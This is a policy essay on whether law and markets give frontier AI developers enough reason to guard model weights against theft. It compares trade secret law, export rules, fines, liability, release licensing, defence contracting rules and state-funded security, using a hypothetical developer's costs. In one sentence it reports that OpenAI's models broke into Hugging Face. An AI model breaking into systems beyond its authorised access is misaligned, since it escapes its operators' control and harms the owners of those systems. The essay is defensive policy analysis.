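Trade secret law may compensate the developer for part of its loss, which slightly reduces its reason to spend on security, much as insurance would. If the developer has a one-in-five chance of collecting $1 billion after a theft, it recovers $200 million on average. A theft then costs it an average of $1.8 billion instead of $2 billion, and the higher security level saves it $108 million a year instead of $120 million.

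Export controls add almost nothing to a developer's reason to prevent theft, because BIS is unlikely to penalise the victim. Even if the developer expected a 1% chance of a $2 billion penalty after each theft, the higher security level would be worth only $1.2 million more a year to it.

The fines in the American state laws are too small to change the developer's choice. A $1 million fine after every theft would make the higher security level worth only $60,000 more a year. If a state instead fined the developer $1 million every year for staying at the lower level, the developer would still save $179 million by staying there and paying the fine.

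If a developer were certain to be penalized each year for weak security, a penalty above $180 million would give it reason to adopt the higher security level. If inspectors had only a one-in-four chance of noticing the weak security, the penalty would have to exceed $720 million. A penalty that applies only after a theft must be larger still, because the higher level prevents only six thefts in a hundred years. It would have to exceed $3 billion per theft, or $6 billion if half of all thefts were never discovered.

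European fines come closer to these amounts. If the developer has worldwide sales of $20 billion a year, the maximum fine of 3 per cent of sales is $600 million, and a 30 per cent chance of that fine each year would be enough. A regulator that started fining developers only recently seems unlikely to impose the maximum so often.

Taking a model off the market could cost a developer more than most fines. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable was unavailable for about 18 days, over misuse rather than theft. The invented developer would make about $990 million in sales over that period. If half of those customers delayed their purchases or switched to its other models, it would lose about $490 million. It would pay for the higher security level if weak security alone carried a yearly chance of roughly 37 per cent of such a suspension, but not if a suspension followed only an actual theft.

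| Rule | Yearly value of the higher level to the developer (cost: $300 million) |
|---|---|
| No rule | $120 million |
| Average recovery of $200 million in court | $108 million |
| $1 million fine after every theft | $120.06 million |
| 18-day suspension after every theft | About $150 million |
| $3 billion fine after every theft | $300 million |
| Certain annual penalty of $180 million for weak security | $300 million |
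| One-in-two yearly chance of an 18-day suspension for weak security | About $365 million |

### Careless owners and their trade secrets

The table leaves out a common argument for trade secret law, which is that it rewards good security because careless owners lose their rights. This argument assumes that ordinary carelessness is enough to lose those rights, that the rights are valuable, and that better security makes owners less likely to lose them.

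Owners who lose their trade secret rights have usually done almost nothing to protect the secret. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, writes that the law requires "only some precautions, not completely effective ones". A developer that already encrypts its weights, limits access and keeps logs has probably done enough in most cases. If so, moving from SL3 to SL4 gives it no additional rights.

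The right to sue under trade secret law is also worth too little to determine whether a developer buys better security. Suppose the hypothetical developer could recover $200 million of a $2 billion loss, but only if it had bought the higher level of security. Its expected yearly loss would be $200 million at the lower level (10 per cent of $2 billion) and $72 million at the higher level (4 per cent of $1.8 billion). The higher level would therefore save it $128 million a year, only $8 million more than without trade secret law. Even if the developer were certain to recover its entire loss, the saving would rise only to $200 million. Exemplary damages could raise it further, but only if the thief paid them.

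Economists have also argued that trade secret law exists partly to make owners spend less on secrecy. Friedman and colleagues distinguish two ways to lose a secret. The chance of losing it through theft or a similar wrong is p, which falls with spending x. The chance of losing it through an accident or reverse engineering is q, which falls with separate spending y. The owner tries to minimise:

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)] × L + x + y

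The part in square brackets is the chance of losing the secret in at least one of these ways. If the law deters some thieves, p is already lower and an extra dollar of x usually achieves less, so the owner spends less on guards. Friedman and colleagues accept that legal and private protection could in theory reinforce each other, but they think this is unlikely. In the invented example, a law that halved the chance of theft at both levels would halve the developer's saving from the higher level, to $60 million.

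Under the same formula, spending against theft is worth less if the owner will probably lose the secret's value some other way. A developer that expects distillation or a better open model to wipe out its advantage within a year has less commercial reason to stop a thief, even though the thief might still use the weights to attack a hospital.

Lemley regards lower spending on secrecy as one of trade secret law's main benefits. DuPont, for instance, did not have to build a temporary roof over its half-finished plant. He cites a study by Robert Sherwood of companies in Mexico and Brazil. Owners there could not rely on the courts, so they built walls, hired armed guards and gave jobs to relatives instead of better-qualified strangers. They were also reluctant to let other companies manufacture for them, even those that could do it more efficiently.

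A client of the lawyer Michael Risch reacted similarly. In China, it installed fingerprint scanners, restricted internet access and filtered outgoing email, while in the United States it took only more standard precautions. Risch attributed the difference to the client's belief that it could not enforce its rights in China. Written Description (2018) called the example "hardly empirically bulletproof", which is fair, since it concerns one company and China may also have had more thieves. But it suggests that companies take more precautions when they expect less help from the law.

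This theory fits frontier weights poorly. Lemley argues that the law is cheaper than guards because an owner pays for guards all the time but goes to court only after a theft. He concedes that a single fence around many secrets may be cheaper than suing over each one, and a few very valuable files on guarded servers are a similar case. A lawsuit is also a poor substitute for security if the thief is a foreign intelligence service. The theory is mainly about secrets such as recipes and manufacturing processes, which competitors can use to make cheaper or better products. It gives little reason to worry that a frontier developer will spend too much on stopping people who might use its model as a weapon.

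Lemley's other main point is that legal protection lets owners share secrets with business partners. A developer benefits commercially because it can place weights with several cloud companies, but each company then has a copy that somebody could steal.

### Export penalties

Export law deters carelessness about theft only if the developer is responsible when a thief transfers its weights abroad, and it usually isn't. Stolen weights often end up abroad and BIS can impose very large fines, but a developer can avoid those fines by checking where it sends its weights and who works with them, without improving its defences against intruders.

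Export licensing helps a little to prevent theft. If a developer needs a licence to send weights abroad, it may keep fewer copies in fewer places, and so have fewer to guard. But it could still keep the remaining copies on a badly protected server.

A licence condition can give a developer a much stronger reason to prevent theft. The licence exception in 4E091, the abandoned control on weights, required foreign recipients to store them securely. Suppose BIS had also made the hypothetical developer's own security a condition. The developer would have paid for the higher security level if the exception was worth more than $180 million a year to it. Export law would then have given the developer a reason to meet a security standard.

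### What a standard needs

The argument for security standards is that they require precautions before a loss, and those precautions can stop a thief whom no court could reach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) discusses the work of Telang, who distinguishes rules that make companies take precautions in advance from rules that impose consequences after something goes wrong.

Acting early helps only if the required controls work. Suppose the invented developer spends its $300 million on measures that exist mostly on paper, and the chance of theft falls only from 10 to 9 per cent. Society then saves $220 million, which is less than the measures cost. Somebody therefore has to test the defences rather than only read the developer's policies.

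A regime also gives a developer reason to prevent theft only if failing its test would leave the developer worse off than passing. Under the California and Illinois laws, a developer can avoid failing by promising less security. The European rules are stricter, but a developer will take them into account only if it expects the Commission to check compliance.

### What companies did when the law changed

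No published study appears to have measured how any of these rules affects the security of model weights. The closest evidence is about ordinary companies, especially those that hold customers' personal data.

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state began requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposed their data. Legislators hoped that embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits would lead companies to improve their security. Thaw's *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* calls these laws a major driver of data protection in American organisations, but measurements of their effect are less encouraging.

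Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, studied how quickly companies update the software that runs their websites, which they control directly. He used the Internet Archive's records to follow 213,810 companies and compared those based in California, which passed the first data breach disclosure law in 2002, with those elsewhere. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. The law led Californian companies to run software that was 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer, or about ten days on average, a difference he considered modest. The effect was larger, about a month, at the companies with the 1,000 most popular websites.

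*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) compares breaches in states before and after they passed a notification law with breaches in states that had not yet passed one. Using data from 2005 to 2019, it finds no reduction in the number of breaches or the number of records exposed. Laws that let individuals sue did no better. The estimates are precise enough to make a large effect unlikely, but the laws may also have revealed breaches that companies would once have concealed, which could hide a real improvement. Other researchers using a similar method did find fewer breaches, especially at companies that relied heavily on sensitive customer data.

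The details of a breach notification law seem to matter. Kesari (2024) found that whether these laws reduced identity theft depended on their design. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* reports that companies increased their security investment only if they faced a stricter law or a higher risk of a breach. Murciano-Goroff describes research by Miller and Tucker, which found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states where they did not have to disclose the loss of encrypted data. Encryption may have helped patients by limiting the damage from a breach, but it does not necessarily keep intruders out.

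Direct rewards can also increase security, at least on a small scale. *Security Incentivization* (2026) found this in an experiment that offered software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt extra grade points for making their code more secure. Students working for grades differ greatly from a company deciding whether to spend $300 million, but the experiment rewarded security directly, whereas notification laws rely mostly on embarrassment.

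The state AI laws probably give a developer less reason to prevent theft than the data breach notification laws do. A company that loses customer data generally has to tell the customers, who can then complain, sue or leave. Under the state AI laws, a developer has to tell California or Illinois that it lost its weights only if someone gets hurt.

Research on trade secret statutes measures how much companies rely on trade secrets rather than what they do to prevent theft. Hussinger (2026), in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*, examined the annual reports of 7,590 listed American companies from 2011 to 2023. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) took effect everywhere at once, so she compared industries in which many companies already declared trade secrets with industries in which few did. After the law, the share of companies declaring trade secrets rose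 about two percentage points more for every ten points by which an industry's earlier share was higher. The number of patent applications showed no such change, which supports her view that the DTSA was responsible.

A company can mention trade secrets in its annual report without improving its security, and the mention might even attract thieves. The Los Angeles Business Journal described a study that compared 39,992 annual reports from 2006 to 2014 with 591 later breaches and found a link between mentioning trade secrets and being hacked. Companies with valuable secrets are probably more attractive targets anyway, so the mention may not be the cause.

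Companies can also respond to a greater threat without improving security. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Innovation in the Age of Cyber Threats* (2020) reports that managers facing more cyber risk filed more patents, many for simpler inventions. Developers can't patent their weights, but they could release new models faster so that a stolen one soon loses its commercial value. That would protect their revenue but do much less to protect anyone the thief uses the stolen model to attack in the meantime.

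### Competition, reputation and customers

Some people doubt that developers need legal pressure. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft can threaten a developer's whole business. If that is right, the $2 billion loss assumed for the invented developer is too low. If a company worth $200 billion expected a theft to destroy 2.5 per cent of its value, the prospect of losing $5 billion would be enough to justify the higher level without any law.

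Developers spend money on security that no law clearly requires. OpenAI tightened access to its weights after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has hired dozens of counterintelligence staff. Their rivals may have to keep up. Gordon told the Smith Brain Trust (2022), an American business school's publication, that when one company improves its security, its competitors have to do the same. He gave the example of the retailer Target, whose data breach pushed other companies towards payment cards with chips.

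Share price evidence gives this view less support. Searle and Vivian (2021), in *Surprisingly Small*, collected the federal criminal trade secret cases brought in the United States from 1996 to 2020 and found 103 in which the victim was a listed company with usable price data. They tested whether the victim's shares did worse than overall market movements would predict when news of the theft came out, and found no statistically significant effect on average. An earlier study had found a fall of 0.89 per cent on the day, but it covered only 11 cases. Searle and Vivian suggest that large companies and their investors now treat such thefts as a routine cost of doing business.

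Frontier developers may be an exception. Shares did fall significantly at companies that spent heavily on research, and more serious crimes also brought losses. One victim in the sample period, the American wind-power company AMSC, lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs after the Chinese company Sinovel stole its technology, according to the Justice Department. Searle and Vivian could study only thefts that led to a prosecution. By then the authorities had usually identified a suspect, which may have reassured investors that the secret would not spread further.

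Customers may put little pressure on a developer to prevent theft of its weights. *Security Incentivization* cites earlier research showing that companies may lack a natural incentive to invest in security if customers won't pay more for it. A bank that uses a hosted model cares about its own data, but theft of the weights need not expose that data or interrupt the service. The bank may also be unable to tell whether the developer is at SL2 or SL4. A large customer could demand an independent test in its contract, but it would have to care enough about harm to others to pay for one.

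*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models when competition leads AI companies to invest in safety, and notes that these incentives can resemble those in information security. Competition can also work against security, because SL4 and SL5 slow research and a developer that adopts them may fall behind rivals that don't. The delay could cost the developer more than the equipment and guards, and the $300 million in the example doesn't include that cost.

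A theft harms the developer's reputation only if people find out about it. Bankruptcy also limits how much the developer can lose, even from a very public theft. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a theft that would do $200 billion of damage to other people than one that would do $20 billion.

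## Proposals for a stronger duty to protect weights

The hypothetical developer in the previous section needed another $180 million a year before the higher security level made financial sense. A government could close that gap by making developers pay for the harm thieves do, withholding a licence or contract until their security improves, or paying for the security.

### Liability for harm done with stolen weights

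Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, set out a broad version of the liability proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced, unpredictable models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, so that developers would be liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. He also wants developers to carry insurance.

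Other proposals would go less far. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, though their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed liability for severe harms with no blanket exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's blueprint states this only as a single principle, and that the whole plan's effectiveness depends on whether someone turns that principle into a workable standard.

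Under negligence, a developer pays damages only if its security was worse than reasonable, while under strict liability it pays regardless. Either rule could be enough to make the invented developer adopt the higher level of security, even if most victims lost their cases. The higher level prevents six thefts in a hundred years, each costing other people $20 billion, so under strict liability it could save the developer up to $1.2 billion a year in damages. The developer needs only $180 million of that to justify the higher level, so a 15 per cent chance that victims collect in full would be enough. Under negligence, a 9 per cent chance might be enough, because a developer at the higher level would owe nothing for the thefts that still happened. However, the 9 per cent figure assumes that a jury can tell which level of security was reasonable, a judgement that strict liability doesn't require.

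Victims might not manage even 15 per cent, because they would have to prove what caused their injury. A hospital would need to show that the attackers used a stolen copy of Larch and that a free model wouldn't have worked just as well. Legislators could tell courts to presume these facts once somebody proves that Larch was stolen. But developers would then have a reason not to look for thefts, so legislators would also need to require them to keep logs and report what the logs show.

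The developer would also blame the thief. A deliberate crime by a stranger often, but not always, relieves a careless owner of responsibility. In Richards v. Stanley (1954), a thief took a car whose owner had left the key in the ignition and injured somebody with it. California's Supreme Court ruled in favour of the owner. A year later, in Richardson v. Ham, young men started an unlocked bulldozer and couldn't stop it, and it ran through a house. The court held that the owners had a duty to guard against strangers using the machine, which was more tempting than a car and could do far more damage. A frontier model seems closer to the bulldozer than to the car in both respects.

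A company can be strictly liable even when thieves cause the harm. In 1973, thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide their theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. In Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable. But those explosives went off where the companies kept them, whereas a stolen model does its damage elsewhere, after a stranger has chosen a target. In 1999, the Third Circuit refused to hold fertiliser makers responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, in which terrorists used fertiliser to make the bomb.

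A statute could settle whether developers are liable for harm done with stolen models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft before Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It may not cover stolen models, because a model that attacks a hospital on a thief's orders is doing what its user intended, even though its developer did not intend it.

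Bankruptcy weakens any kind of liability. If the hypothetical developer was worth $10 billion and a theft had already cost it $2 billion, its victims could collect no more than $8 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would then buy the higher level of security only if victims had at least about a 38 per cent chance of winning.

The usual proposal is compulsory insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site, and must all contribute if one operator's accident costs more than that. The insurance and contributions together would cover roughly $16 billion. Because each operator may have to pay for another's accident, operators have good reason to monitor each other's safety. But the operators of nearly a hundred reactors share those contributions, while the United States has only about five frontier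 AI developers, so each developer would have to promise $4 billion to cover a $20 billion loss.

Insurance also does little to prevent theft unless the insurer tests the developer's defences and charges more for weak ones. Insurers may not want to offer this cover at all. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required the cyber policies sold in its market to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks, and developers are least able to stop theft by states. The government could insure the excluded losses, but taxpayers would then carry some of the risk that liability was supposed to put on the developer.

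### Permission to release a model

A regulator that checks security in advance doesn't have to prove what a thief later did. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that could lead to such checks. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

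| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Condition of release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Government approval | Government safety standards, and the government can block a model |
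| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Weights | The July version counts any theft as a safety incident | No specific duty reported | No specific duty reported |

FRONTIER deals with stolen weights most directly. Its July version defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to or exfiltration of weights, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* interprets the bill as requiring developers to report such an incident even if nobody had been hurt. That would fill a gap in the California and Illinois laws, under which the developer of Larch would not have to report a theft until somebody was injured.

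FRONTIER grew out of a longer June draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have required large developers to publish a framework covering the cybersecurity of their weights, much as the state laws do. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would also have had the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the measures that protect weights.

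The June draft's penalties were much larger than the states'. Roll Call reported a maximum of $1 million a day, which comes to $365 million over a full year. If a regulator had a one-in-two chance of noticing weak security and imposing the full-year fine, the hypothetical developer would have just enough reason to improve. As under the state laws, though, the developer might be able to avoid the fine by promising less.

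MONITOR and SAFE AI could produce a firmer rule, though neither singles out weights. Under MONITOR, the regulator could refuse to approve a model until its developer reached SL3. Under SAFE AI, the government could include protection against theft in its safety standards. Jacobs defended this approach in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), saying that "no industry gets to police itself". In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups also asked for binding standards written by the government rather than by the companies.

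A check before release may come too late to prevent a theft. A thief can take the weights as soon as training ends, or an earlier checkpoint before then, and a developer may never release its best model. SAFE AI partly meets this objection because its evaluators would also test models before a developer used them internally. Requiring a licence to hold the weights of any model above some threshold would meet it more fully.

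Nuclear law has worked this way for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses operators, tells them what kind of attackers they must be able to stop, and stages mock attacks on power plants at least every three years. But it doesn't require reactor operators to defend against an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government, because it considers that the state's job. A similar licence for model weights might require something like SL3 and leave defence against the most capable spies to the government.

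Any such system also needs inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a check before release constrains developers only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It adds that, with only about five developers to assess, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill gives a new Under Secretary a long list of rules to write and testers to license, but creates the post in a definition that specifies little beyond its being filled by the Commerce Secretary. SAFE AI's problem is delay, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

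Testing models can put their weights at risk. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would have required developers to give the government their weights on request or keep their models off the market. Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* argues that access across the whole government would needlessly expose unreleased models to theft, and proposes limiting access to vetted teams with security missions. SAFE AI's plan to put evaluators inside the companies avoids most of this danger if the evaluators use the developer's secure machines and take no copies.

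Requiring permission to release a model also raises the free speech problem that 4E091 might have faced. Mark and Scher (2025), who work at two AI safety organisations, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they still regard restrictions on open releases or on access to hosted models as a prior restraint. A rule about how a developer stores its secret files should be easier to defend, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing or using a model.

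### Conditions in government contracts

The government can demand better security from the companies it buys from without new powers over the whole industry. The Defense Department has done this for about ten years, in four steps.

A clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's rulebook for purchases, requires contractors to protect certain sensitive but unclassified information. They must report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours of discovering them, whether or not anyone was harmed, and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. They must also include the clause in their contracts with any subcontractors that handle the information.

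The clause then refers to NIST SP 800-171, a list of controls. The version the department uses has 110 requirements, such as a second login check, encryption and access logs. Contractors score themselves, starting at 110 and subtracting points for each requirement they don't meet. The lowest possible score is minus 203.

For years, the department mostly relied on contractors to score themselves honestly. It is now phasing in a certification system, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels:

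- Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and contractors check themselves every year.
- Level 2 has all 110, and for many contracts an accredited outside assessor must check them every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at well-resourced attackers, and the department's own assessors do the checking.

At every level, a senior company official must confirm each year that the company still complies. Under the department's timetable, outside certificates were to become a regular condition of new contracts from 10 November 2026.

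The last step is a penalty under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered.

For example, MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 to the Defense Department in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that its true score was minus 142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after prosecutors subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, in which the government did not need to show that anything had been stolen. The whistleblower received $851,000.

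That last feature would be valuable for weights because the government could punish weak security without waiting for a theft that nobody may ever discover. The reward also matters, because a security engineer who knew that a developer had lied about its defences could earn a large sum by telling the government, while the Illinois law only protects such an engineer from retaliation.

The existing rules would not cover most weights, though. The DFARS clause protects information that the government supplies or that a contractor produces for it, and a commercial model's weights are usually neither. CMMC also exempts purchases solely of commercial off-the-shelf products. The 110 requirements in SP 800-171 would improve a careless developer's security, but NIST didn't design them to protect a two-terabyte file spread across thousands of chips. The SL5 Standard adapts the larger NIST catalogue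 from which SP 800-171 comes, so the department could write a version of the requirements for weights without starting from scratch.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover weights and the risk of theft, and build on existing systems such as CMMC. The department does not appear to have published a final version. The industry should expect some cost, since Chambers' *White House Issues New Executive Order as AI Advances Continue* warned in the context of June's executive order that companies working under CMMC and the DFARS clauses could need major upgrades.

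A developer can avoid contract rules by not selling to the government. In 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The hypothetical developer would accept the higher level of security only if federal work brought it more than $180 million a year in profit. A $200 million contract probably wouldn't yield that much. The condition would be more effective if every federal agency adopted it, or if it also applied to cloud companies, which host several developers' models and earn much more from the government.

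Developers might also treat certification as paperwork, because an assessor confirms that a company has all 110 controls without trying to steal the weights. The government could require a test attack in the contract and pay only developers that pass it. The False Claims Act would then apply to a developer that cheated on the test, but not to one that took it honestly and failed.

### Protection that the state pays for

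Nevo points to the same gap between private and public losses but wants the government to do much of the work of protecting weights. In his example, a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war. The flaw doesn't harm the developer in peacetime, so the developer has little reason to look for it. Nevo has also criticised Google DeepMind's published plan to use only SL2 security even for models that substantially help people cause mass casualties. RAND doesn't expect SL2 to stop criminal syndicates or insiders.

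His proposed sprint would last two or three years, and the White House would coordinate the defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies. The NSA would help developers search their software for flaws. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would work on rewriting insecure programs and proving mathematically that important ones behave as designed. The government would share some of its technology for tamper-resistant hardware, which it has sometimes kept from companies. BIS would map the suppliers of AI chips and software. Intelligence agencies would tell developers about threats and speed up security clearances for key staff.

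Nevo also proposes building secure data centres in stages, beginning with a study of sites and costs. Small pilot facilities would come next, running finished models but not training them. They could house models that developers found to be dangerous only after training them. If the pilots worked, full-scale facilities would follow. The government would own these and run them with private partners, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

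Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, also argue that the US government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision for the companies. They direct their proposals to the president, who can order agencies to act but needs Congress to fund a programme costing tens of billions of dollars.

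Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for security at some of the richest companies in the world. In the invented example, a yearly subsidy of slightly more than $180 million would persuade the developer to adopt the higher security level, and other people would avoid an average of $1.2 billion in losses. The public would gain more than it spent, but the subsidy would reward the developer for having refused to pay. The government could require developers to pay for their own protection against criminals and insiders, and subsidise only the defences against foreign states. It could also recover the subsidy through fees, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for nearly all of its budget.

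Protection would also add to the considerable control the government already has over developers. The Center for American Progress reports that in summer 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it broadly after the administration approved. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system whose terms the administration hasn't published. If the government also owned the building that held the weights, it could cut off a developer's access to its own model. Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to require them. Developers could adopt the software and hardware in their own data centres, which would give the government much less power than moving the weights into government facilities.

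A few large developers would probably get most of the benefit, because they have the models the government most wants to protect and can afford the staff to work with intelligence agencies. Smaller rivals might lose out if customers and officials trusted only models from the secure sites. But safer chips and verified software would cost these companies less if the government paid for the research and made the results widely available. Putting several developers' models in one facility would also mean that a single break-in could expose all of them.

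Outside researchers could lose access to model weights. Nevo would admit only vetted people who need to enter the facility for their work, and many academics, particularly foreign ones, would find it hard to qualify. They could still send questions to a model from outside, but they couldn't study its internal calculations. Outsiders would then be least able to examine the models that are most dangerous to lose. To prevent this, Congress could reserve places and computing time for independent evaluators when it pays for the facilities.
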